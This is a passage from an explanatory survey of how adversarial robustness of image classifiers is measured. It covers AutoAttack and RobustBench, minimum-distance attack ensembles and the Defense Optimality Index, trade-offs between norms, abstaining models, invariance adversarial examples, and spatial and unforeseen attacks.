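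$$\text{DLR}(x)=-\frac{f_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}f_j(x)}{f_{(1)}(x)-f_{(3)}(x)}$$

It is positive only when the classifier is wrong. Like FAB, it does not depend on the scale of the logits.

AutoAttack's four attacks fail on different models. On one CIFAR-10 network, the first attack left a robust accuracy of 89.48% and the second reduced it to zero. On another, FAB found no errors, the better of the two APGD attacks left 32.34%, and Square Attack left 20.44%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend it as a minimum test for any new defence.

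AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so the developers of a defence cannot weaken the test by choosing poor ones. Croce and colleagues also rerun it on submitted models. It takes fairly little compute because it stops attacking an image as soon as it finds an error. On 13 of the models that Scionis and colleagues tested in ℓ∞, it used 192 to 6,691 forward and backward passes per image.

A fixed budget also lets a benchmark test the robustness that developers claim. If they train a network to withstand changes up to 8/255, its failure at 16/255 does not refute their claim. Croce and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, drew criticism for testing models on kinds of perturbation they had not been trained for and for allowing excessively large changes. The usual budgets are also small enough that the correct label should stay the same, which becomes doubtful for larger changes.

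RobustBench accepts only models that AutoAttack can test reliably. It excludes classifiers that have generally zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimisation problem for each input. AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, because this suggests masked gradients. The warning was prompted by the network on which FAB found no adversarial examples. The network's developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack found 18.5%, and running Square Attack 30 times from different random starts reduced this to 7.4%. If an outside attack lowers a model's robust accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows that result too.

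*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, but objects that it lists no normally trained models for comparison. *VanillaBench* reports that the newest robust models come closer than early ones did to the accuracy of normally trained models on unperturbed images, though the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

Robust accuracy seems to have risen slowly. In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 entry had 66.56% at 8/255. Among the models that Scionis and colleagues tested in 2026, the highest AutoAttack figure was 67.8%, for two networks from 2023 and 2024. They used 1,000 test images instead of the full 10,000, and may not have tested the current leader.

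### How a ranking can flip

Suppose we test two models on the same five images. Model A has a minimum distance of 0.6 on all five. Model B has a minimum distance of 0.2 on two of them and 1.5 on the other three.

| Budget | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% |

Classifier A would rank far ahead of B on a leaderboard with a budget of 0.5, but far behind it on one with a budget of 1. Both rankings would be correct, because the better choice depends on how large a change an attacker can make.

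The curves of real networks cross in the same way. Scionis and colleagues label two CIFAR-10 networks C19 and C9. Under AutoAttack in ℓ2, their robust accuracies are 71.1% and 58.9%, respectively, at the standard budget of 0.5, but C9 overtakes C19 at larger budgets.

### The two frontiers and the Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues took 20 CIFAR-10 models (C1 to C20) and 10 ImageNet models (I1 to I10) from RobustBench and other public sources. For each model, they estimated minimum distances in the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms on 1,000 images.

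Their attack frontier is the smallest distance that any attack in a pool found for each image, which is also how AttackBench defines its imaginary best attack. The pool contains seven minimum-norm algorithms, including FMN, DDN, σ-zero and a new minimum-norm version of APGD. Most can restart from five random points, and all can target each of nine wrong labels.

Running everything would take too long for routine use, so Scionis and colleagues looked for a small ensemble that comes close to the frontier. They measure cost in queries, where one query is one forward or backward pass, and build the ensemble step by step:

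1. Start with no attacks.
2. List every affordable way of giving one attack more queries, up to 1,000 for each run.
3. For each option, divide the gain in average optimality by the number of extra queries, and take the option with the highest result.
4. Repeat until the query limit is used up or nothing improves the score.

If one option adds 2 points for 400 queries and another adds 1 point for 100, the procedure takes the second. It produced ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Scionis and colleagues built them using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. Average optimality differed by less than 0.4 points between the two groups, so the choice of attacks carried over to new models of a similar kind.

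The defence frontier is the counterpart for models. For each image, it takes the largest distance that any of the models achieved, as if an imaginary model combined the best of all of them. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a model m is the area under its robustness curve as a share of the area under this frontier:

$$\text{DOI}(m)=\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}}\rho_m(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}}\rho_{\text{def}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}=\frac{\text{mean of } d_i^{\,m}}{\text{mean of } \max_{k} d_i^{\,k}}$$

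Here d_i^m is the distance of image i for model m, and ε_def is the budget at which the defence frontier reaches zero. If the attacks find an error on every image, no curve extends past ε_def, so each area is a mean distance.

In the example of models A and B, the frontier distances are 0.6 on two images and 1.5 on three, with a mean of 1.14. Model A has a mean of 0.6 and a DOI of 53%. Model B has a mean of 0.98 and a DOI of 86%. DOI divides the mean minimum distance of every model in the pool by the same frontier mean, so ranking by DOI gives the same order as ranking by mean minimum distance.

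### The ensembles compared with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues compared their 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 models they had set aside, measuring optimality over the whole curve and robust accuracy at the standard budget. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The table's average optimality for AutoAttack is calculated from the published scores for each model.

| Norm | Optimality, AutoAttack | Optimality, ensemble | Ensemble at least as strong at the standard budget | Robust accuracy under the ensemble, relative to AutoAttack |
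|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 10 of 13 models | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack was slightly stronger than the ensembles in ℓ∞ at the standard budget, the setting that matters most for RobustBench. Its largest lead among these models was on I6, an ImageNet network, where it reduced robust accuracy to 32.2% and the ensemble reduced it to 33.1%. The ensembles did best in ℓ2 on ImageNet, where robust accuracy on I3 was 15.5% under the ensemble and 20.3% under AutoAttack.

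Neither comparison is entirely even. AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the real curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. The optimality score also measures closeness to the best results from the same pool of attacks that the ensembles are drawn from. The comparison at the standard budget favors AutoAttack, which concentrates on that budget, while the ensembles were tuned to whole curves.

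The attacks also differ in how many queries they use. An ensemble uses its full query allowance on every image, whereas AutoAttack used about 2,200 queries per image on I3 and about 7,000 on the most robust of the 13 networks in ℓ2. But the ensemble's queries produce the entire curve, while AutoAttack's test only a single budget. AutoAttack is therefore a good choice for checking a claim at 8/255 in ℓ∞, and the ensembles suit questions about other budgets or norms.

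### Ranks at different budgets and in different norms

When Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the CIFAR-10 models at ten ℓ2 budgets, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of this movement means little, because at very small budgets the ranking nearly matches a ranking by ordinary accuracy, and at very large budgets the models are separated by only the few images they still classify correctly under attack.

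The norm can matter even more. These are the DOI ranks of six CIFAR-10 models, with 1 as the best of 20:

| Model | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

C10 and C11 have the same architecture and come from the same paper, so they make the closest comparison. The version trained against ℓ2 attacks ranks higher in three norms, and the version trained against ℓ∞ attacks ranks higher in ℓ∞.

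Ranks can exaggerate small differences. C6 ranks 16th in ℓ2 with a DOI of 54.2%, but the tenth-ranked model has only 57.9%. In ℓ∞, the gap between C6 (87.7%) and C8 (43.3%) is large.

The rankings of the ten ImageNet models, all trained against ℓ∞ attacks, agree more closely. Three networks by Singh, Croce and Hein are in the top four in every norm. But two models with almost the same ℓ∞ result can differ widely in another norm. I1 and I2 have robust accuracies of 45.3% and 46.1% at a budget of 4/255 in ℓ∞, but 4.8% and 25.6% at a budget of 3 in ℓ2.

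### Why one norm cannot stand in for another

The inequalities between the norms turn a distance in one norm into a guaranteed distance in another, but the guarantee is usually too small to be useful, as it was for smoothing certificates in ℓ∞. The table applies the inequalities to CIFAR-10 images, starting from the standard budget in each norm. The ℓ1 budget is 12, the value Scionis and colleagues used.

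| Known distance | Guaranteed in ℓ1 | Guaranteed in ℓ2 | Guaranteed in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in ℓ1 | 12 | 0.22 | 1/255 |
| 0.5 in ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 0.03 | 0.03 | 8/255 |

No guarantee in one norm extends to the standard budget of another, but real networks often do better than guaranteed. C6, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, kept 62.7% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 but only 7.8% at an ℓ1 budget of 12.

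Weak guarantees do not settle whether a better network could be robust in every norm. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that, in a simple statistical setting, robustness to one kind of perturbation must trade off against robustness to another.

A made-up example shows how such a conflict can arise. Each input has one strong entry, which is 1 for the label "plus" and −1 for "minus". It also has 100 weak entries, which are all 0.05 for "plus" and −0.05 for "minus". One attacker may change every entry by up to 0.1, an ℓ∞ budget. The other may make changes that add up to 2, an ℓ1 budget. Here is what each can do to a "plus" input:

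| The classifier looks at | ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 | ℓ1 attack of size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the strong entry | falls from 1 to 0.9, still right | falls from 1 to −1, wrong |
| the sum of the weak entries | falls from 5 to −5, wrong | falls from 5 to 3, still right |

Each classifier withstands one attack completely and the other not at all. No classifier can withstand both. By reversing the weak entries of a "plus" input, the ℓ∞ attacker can produce an input whose strong entry is 1 and whose weak entries are all −0.05. The ℓ1 attacker can produce the same input from a "minus" input by reversing the strong entry. Whichever label the classifier gives this input, one of the attackers has caused an error. If the two labels are equally common, robust accuracy against both attackers is therefore at most 50%.

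Tramèr and Boneh found similar trade-offs on real images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, where networks trained against several kinds of attack did worse than networks trained against only one. An MNIST network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks reached only 50% robust accuracy. They attribute this partly to gradient masking, so the result does not show how large the unavoidable trade-off is. They also built attacks that mix two kinds of perturbation, which lowered accuracy further, so a network can withstand each kind separately and still fail against a combination.

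*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) proposes multi-steepest descent (MSD), a method for training against several norms. At each step of the training attack, MSD tries one move suited to each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. It was difficult to compare with the earlier method because Tramèr and Boneh had used smaller CIFAR-10 budgets (4/255 in ℓ∞ and 7.84 in ℓ1) and had not mentioned restarting their attacks. Restarts could have lowered their figures.

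The table compares C9, a network trained with MSD, with C11, which was trained against ℓ2 attacks alone. The comparison uses the lower of the AutoAttack and 12,000-query ensemble results.

| Budget | C9, trained for three norms | C11, trained for ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 in ℓ1 | 40.3% | 43.1% |
| 0.5 in ℓ2 | 58.9% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 35.5% | 44.0% |

C11 is more robust than C9 in all three norms that C9 was trained for, so a list of the norms used in training is a poor guide to how broadly robust a network is. Training for several norms may still help, since C11 is newer and the two networks differ in more than the choice of norm. An image counts as robust to all three kinds of change only if it is robust to each of them, so C9's accuracy against the three together is at most 35.5%.

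### Testing the index

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the DOI depends on the pool of models. The pool affects the scores but not the order. Adding a third model with a distance of 3 on every image would lower A's score from 53% to 20% and B's from 86% to 33%, and B would still lead. Because a score of 80% can't be interpreted without knowing which models are in the pool, they published a fixed reference pool.

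The choice of budgets has a larger effect. The DOI doesn't require picking one budget, but it gives equal weight to every budget from zero to ε_def, including those far larger than any the developers had in mind. In ℓ2, C8 ranks 14th at the standard budget of 0.5 but third by DOI. In ℓ∞, C6 ranks first by DOI, although C4 and C19 are about one point ahead of it at 8/255. For someone who cares only about changes up to 8/255, the curve in that range is a better guide than the DOI.

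The DOI is a mean, so it is also sensitive to a few very large distances. If one of model A's five distances were 6 instead of 0.6, A's mean would rise from 0.6 to 1.68, and A would overtake B because of a single image. Some of those large distances may come from changes that alter what the picture shows, and a model scores higher on the index for keeping its original answer despite them.

All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so the ensembles have no gradient-free attack like Square Attack. Scionis and colleagues say that they cannot faithfully evaluate defences that mask their gradients. For the network whose robust accuracy Square Attack cut to 7.4%, an ensemble without such an attack might have produced a much higher curve and an undeservedly high rank. The rankings hardly changed between 4,000 and 12,000 queries, but this is weak evidence that they are correct, because all three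 ensembles draw on the same pool and can miss the same weaknesses.

Scionis and colleagues propose a shortcut that is sensible for deciding which models deserve more testing, but it can't prove which model is more robust, because every curve is an upper estimate. They run the 4,000-query ensemble on a new model and reject it if its curve already lies below the 12,000-query curve of an established one, since more queries can only lower the new model's curve. In their example, C9's curve lies below C6's throughout in ℓ∞. But a better attack could lower C6's curve as well, perhaps by more. Proving that C6 is more robust would require a lower bound for C6 and an upper bound for C9.

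### A model that may decline to answer

C14 comes last in every norm. Its robust accuracy is zero at the standard budgets in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and its DOI in those norms is between 1.2% and 1.5%. Scionis and colleagues do not explain these results, but the network's design may be the reason.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, designed it to reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them correctly. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label with high confidence everywhere within the budget. This method teaches it to become less confident as the change grows. For a perturbation of ℓ∞ size s, the target output gives the correct label the probability

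$$\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{K},\qquad \lambda=\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{s}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

and divides the rest equally among the other K − 1 labels. With ten labels, the target for the correct label is 41% at a tenth of the budget and 10.1% at half of it, where each wrong label has 10.0%. From there a tiny further change is enough to put a wrong label first.

At test time the network declines to answer if its highest probability is below a threshold τ. Stutz and colleagues set τ so that the network rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images it would have classified correctly. For a model like this, the natural minimum distance is the size of the smallest change that produces a wrong answer with enough confidence to pass:

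$$d_p^{\,\tau}(x,y)=\min_\delta\|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta)\ne y,\quad \max_c p_c(x+\delta)\ge\tau$$

The extra condition can only increase the distance. RobustBench and Scionis et al. omit it, so they count a low-confidence wrong label as an error even when the complete system would have given no answer.

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, Stutz and colleagues measured an error rate of 95.0% without the threshold and 63.0% with it. The 95.0% is close to the 100% that Scionis and colleagues found at the slightly larger budget of 8/255. Ignoring the rejections therefore very probably explains most of C14's poor result.

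It does not account for all of it. Taking the worst result of seven attacks for each image raised the error with rejection to 68.4%, against 62.7% for a network with ordinary adversarial training and the same right to reject. The advantage appeared in norms that training had not covered. These are the worst-case error rates with rejection, including those of a network trained with MSD:

| Budget on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary adversarial training | MSD | Confidence-calibrated |
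|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 in ℓ∞ | 62.7% | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| 0.06 in ℓ∞ | 93.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| 2 in ℓ2 | 98.4% | 88.5% | 52.2% |
| 24 in ℓ1 | 98.4% | 68.6% | 58.8% |
| 10 in ℓ0 | 74.4% | 39.2% | 23.0% |

Without rejection, Scionis and colleagues rank the MSD network C9 far above the confidence-calibrated network C14 in every norm, but C14 has the lower error in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 when rejection is allowed.

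The figures with rejection are less reliable, because confident errors are harder to find. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the best single attack on the confidence-calibrated network caused errors on 23.6% of images, while all the attacks combined caused errors on 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. A stronger attack might therefore narrow the confidence-calibrated network's advantage in the table.

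This error rate also leaves out the harm that rejection can cause. If an attacker makes the network decline every altered image, the measure counts no errors. The rejections are harmless if a person then checks the images, but not if the system has to act on them at once.

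## A certified digit classifier that disagrees with human judgement

The definition of the minimum adversarial distance treats the original label as correct for every altered image. If the alteration turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier that still labels it "3" counts as robust. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made such images for an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. On 50 digits altered by hand, the network's labels matched people's only 12% of the time.

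These images are called invariance adversarial examples. The change stays within the budget and people see a different digit, but the model's answer stays the same. In ordinary adversarial examples, the model's answer changes but the digit people see does not.

### How to change a digit within a budget

The automatic ℓ∞ attack doesn't use the classifier at all:

1. Choose a wrong label that suits the digit. A 1, for example, always gets 7 or 4 as its target.
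2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images of that target by limited amounts, which should leave their labels unchanged.
3. Find the transformed image closest to the test digit.
4. Move the pixels of the test digit towards that image, each by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can darken a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on the black background. At 0.5, the attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then be correct on digits with different labels.

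The ℓ0 version searches for the smallest set of pixels that changes the digit. It compares the test digit with the nearest transformed image, keeps only the pixels that differ by more than 0.5, and groups them into clusters. It then tries every combination of clusters and uses a generative model to pick the most convincing result. Successful examples changed a median of 25 of the 784 pixels. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the perturbation limit.

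Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Digits | Budget | People agreed on a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 0% |
| Automatic, ℓ0 | no fixed limit | 55% |
| Automatic, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 88% |

On the 100 automatic examples at 0.4, the certified network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A network that never changed its answer would get the same two agreement scores, because people switched to a new label on 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade digits.

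On the automatic examples at 0.4 that had changed people's answers, an undefended network agreed with the new labels 51% of the time, compared with 16% for a network with adversarial training at 0.3 and 8% for Binary-ABS, another defended model. Binary-ABS had a reported robust accuracy of 60% at the same budget. These percentages come from only a few dozen images, but in a series of networks trained at budgets from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people also fell as the training budget grew. Even training at budgets below 0.1 made agreement worse than with no defence.

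Earlier work had found the same kind of fault without limiting the size of the change. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. They partly blamed the standard cross-entropy loss. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) limited such changes to an ℓp budget and found that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to them than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues keep the size limit because they look only at the classifier's final answer. Without a limit, any ordinary digit that the network mistakes for an 8 would count as an altered 8.

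### When a larger distance is a fault

A certificate proves that the classifier's answer is constant within a radius. This amounts to robustness only if the right answer is constant there too. Let O(x) be the label that people give to image x, with ⊥ for images they cannot label. The smallest change that gives a correctly labelled image a new meaning has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\|:\ O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

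A classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer at that point. Under the usual definition, this would count as an error, so the classifier's minimum adversarial distance would be at most ε*(x). If another classifier has a certified radius larger than ε*(x), it must give a wrong answer somewhere within that radius. Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, so a classifier with an ℓ0 certificate for 20 or more pixels on that image must make a mistake.

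Keeping every radius below ε* avoids this fault but leaves out many harmless changes. A distance is aligned with people's judgement if, for every image x, all images with the same label are closer to x than any image with a different label. The ℓp norms are not aligned, so for some x there is an image x₁ that shows the same thing but is further away than x₂, the nearest image that shows something else. Any radius that covers x₁ therefore also covers x₂, where a constant answer is certainly wrong, while a radius small enough to exclude x₂ does not rule out an error at x₁.

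Tramèr and colleagues call this a fundamental tradeoff. It limits what keeping a classifier's answer constant within a ball can achieve, but it does not rule out a classifier that labels both x₁ and x₂ correctly.

They also prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as the classification task. Given such a distance, one could store a single example of each digit and give every new image the label of its nearest example. This label would always be right, because the example with the correct label is always the closest. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one could define an aligned distance as 0 between two images with the same label and 1 otherwise.

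### Why ordinary test data do not reveal the fault

A network can keep its answer constant over too large a radius and still score well on the test set, because the data contain few of the images it misclassifies as a result. MNIST digits, for example, are centred and straightened. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, though presumably a poor one for digits in general. This number is also very stable, because a change of 0.4 cannot move a fully black or white pixel across 0.5.

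They construct a simple task in which such a clue misleads the classifier. In a simplified version with specific numbers, the first entry of each input is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the true label. The second entry is 1 or −1. It is almost unrelated to the label in general, but it matches the label in 99% of the collected data.

A classifier that uses only the second entry has 99% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99, because no change below 1 can reverse that entry. But a change slightly larger than 0.5 can reverse the first entry, and with it the true label. An attacker can therefore make the classifier's answer differ from the true label on every input.

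Training on rotated and shifted digits weakens such clues. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often on the altered digits, though those trained at large ℓ∞ budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### A small shift with a large size

Conversely, changes that don't affect meaning can be very large in ℓp norms. For example, shifting a white vertical stroke, 3 pixels wide and 20 tall, one pixel to the right on a black background turns 20 pixels on its left edge black and 20 pixels just beyond its right edge white.

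| Norm | Size of the shift |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 40 |
| ℓ1 | 40 |
| ℓ2 | √40 ≈ 6.3 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 |

The shifted stroke still looks like a 1, but the shift is twice as large in ℓ0 as the change that turned the 3 into a 5. In ℓ∞, the shift is as large as any change can be.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested networks on shifts of about 10% of the image width and rotations of up to 30 degrees. The attacker controls only three numbers, two for the shift and one for the angle, so the researchers could try a grid of 775 combinations on every image. The table gives the accuracy when an image counts as an error if the network fails on any of those combinations.

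| Network | Unaltered | Shifts only | Shifts and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 89.8% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 98.7% | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 66.2% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 80.2% | 59.0% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 60.4% | 31.4% |

A 30-degree rotation is easy to notice, but shifts of at most three pixels alone reduced the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network's accuracy to 34.1%, far below the ordinary network's. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that nothing left the frame, accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so lost image content does not explain the errors.

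Gradient attacks work well for ℓp changes but did badly here. On the ordinary MNIST network, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy to 79.8%, while taking the worst of ten random transformations reduced it to 73.3%. The loss has many local maxima as the angle and shift vary, and the gradient search gets stuck in them.

The weakness can be at least partly fixed. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on the worst of ten random transformations of each image and, at test time, took a vote among their predictions for several transformed copies. Accuracy on the full grid rose to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

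### How high robust accuracy can go on CIFAR-10

The standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for photographs may already exceed ε* for some images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that set a record of 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. From training runs with different amounts of data and computation, they extrapolated that robust accuracy would level off near 90% no matter how much of either was added. They estimated that reaching the human level they measured would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

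To see whether people would do better, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered images that the network had misclassified. The three people classified about 64% of them correctly on average. If they had also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, as the network did, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had apparently turned the image into a recognisable object of another class. The rest showed no clear object. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

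A network that labelled these pictures as people do would therefore score at most about 93% on the full set, apart from lucky guesses. But higher scores are mathematically possible. If no two test images with different labels lie within 16/255 of each other, some classifier is constant within 8/255 of every image and scores 100%. Part of its score would come from giving the original label to pictures that people now read differently, and it would rank higher on a leaderboard as a result.

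The estimate is rough because it comes from only three people, all on the research team. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, which means they misread between 11% and 15% of the originals, depending on whether the 25% is a difference in points or a proportion. These errors would account for three or four of the 9.5 points that people lost. However, the attack targeted the network. Changes aimed at people might fool them more often, so 90% may overstate human robustness at this budget.

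Larger perturbation budgets are harder to justify. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and they name defences that aimed to keep a classifier's answer constant under changes of up to 32/255.

People may notice a change well before they misread the image. In human trials, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people were poor at detecting small perturbations but much better at detecting large ones. The paper suggests that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks, at least where a human operator is watching. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies very large changes that leave the model's label the same. It treats as an open question whether robustness to small changes also protects against these attacks. For changes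 within the usual MNIST budgets, the results of Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such robustness makes models more vulnerable to attacks that leave the label the same.

### What real attackers can do

Most research on defences assumes an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this assumption in more than fifty papers and looked for a real system where it holds. They found no convincing case in which the attacker's change had to be imperceptible.

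Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film it off a television, because viewers will put up with the worse picture. A spammer designs an image from scratch and has no original to stay close to. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

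Gilmer and colleagues then tested the MNIST network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which had withstood all published ℓ∞ attacks at 0.3. They let the attack change any pixel by any amount, except those within two steps of a bright stroke. The digits remained legible, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing random lines across the digit also caused errors, after a median of six tries. A larger ℓp ball would not solve the problem, because one big enough to include the altered backgrounds would also contain images of other digits.

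An attacker can submit unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary images. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with the emphasis on how many errors a model makes. He argues that attackers care more about whether an error is easy to find and repeat, and that designers should weigh accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attacks. In one comparison the paper reproduces, a robust model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

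Supporters of ℓp tests can answer that these tests have clear rules and need no human raters. If a small change cannot alter the meaning of an image, the altered image keeps the original's label, so a program can check the model's answer. Goodfellow and his co-authors chose ℓp changes as a toy problem for this reason, hoping that its solution would carry over to other problems. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* concludes that this has not happened so far.

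Rotations and altered backgrounds lie outside the ℓ∞ perturbation model, so they don't refute claims about ℓ∞ robustness, although *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* considers such attacks useful research. The digits from Tramèr and colleagues are a harder case because they lie within the stated radius. The proof still holds, but the digits undermine the assumption that the correct label stays the same within that radius.

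*Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness* (2022) adds that a defence that does badly on ℓp tests is much less likely to be robust in real use. This is convincing for radii below ε*, since an attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too. It is a reason to treat ℓp robustness as a minimum requirement, but not to expect a model with a larger distance to do better against other attacks.

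### Perceptual distances and unforeseen attacks

One alternative is to replace the ℓp norm with a distance closer to human vision. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), by Laidlaw and colleagues, uses LPIPS, which compares the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network. They report that the changes allowed by a limit on this distance closely approximate those that people cannot see, and that training against such changes helps with kinds of attack not used in training.

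Such a distance can be much better than an ℓp norm without being strictly aligned, which would require solving the classification task. It also depends on a network that may have its own blind spots. It is meant to capture changes people cannot see, so it leaves out the cropped boxing match and the altered backgrounds, where people see the change and still classify the images correctly.

Another approach keeps several simple kinds of change and tests models on ones that their developers did not train for. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used six attacks, including elastic warping, artificial fog and snow, and changes to the compressed form of a JPEG image. For each attack, they compared a model's accuracy with the best that adversarial training against that same attack had achieved, and set the latter to 100. These are results for networks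 trained on 100 ImageNet classes:

| Training | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best budget | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Some ℓ∞ training improved robustness to the attacks as a whole, but beyond a moderate training budget, the ℓ∞ score kept rising for a while as the average score against the other attacks fell. Ranking these networks by ℓ∞ robustness would put one of the less broadly robust ones first.

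In a 2023 version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to nineteen attacks and chose eight for a benchmark on the full ImageNet. The benchmark score is a classifier's average accuracy under these attacks at medium strength. They ran a human study to check that the pictures kept their meaning at that strength, which helps avoid rewarding the excessive constancy found on MNIST.

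| Network | Unaltered | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 adversarial training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
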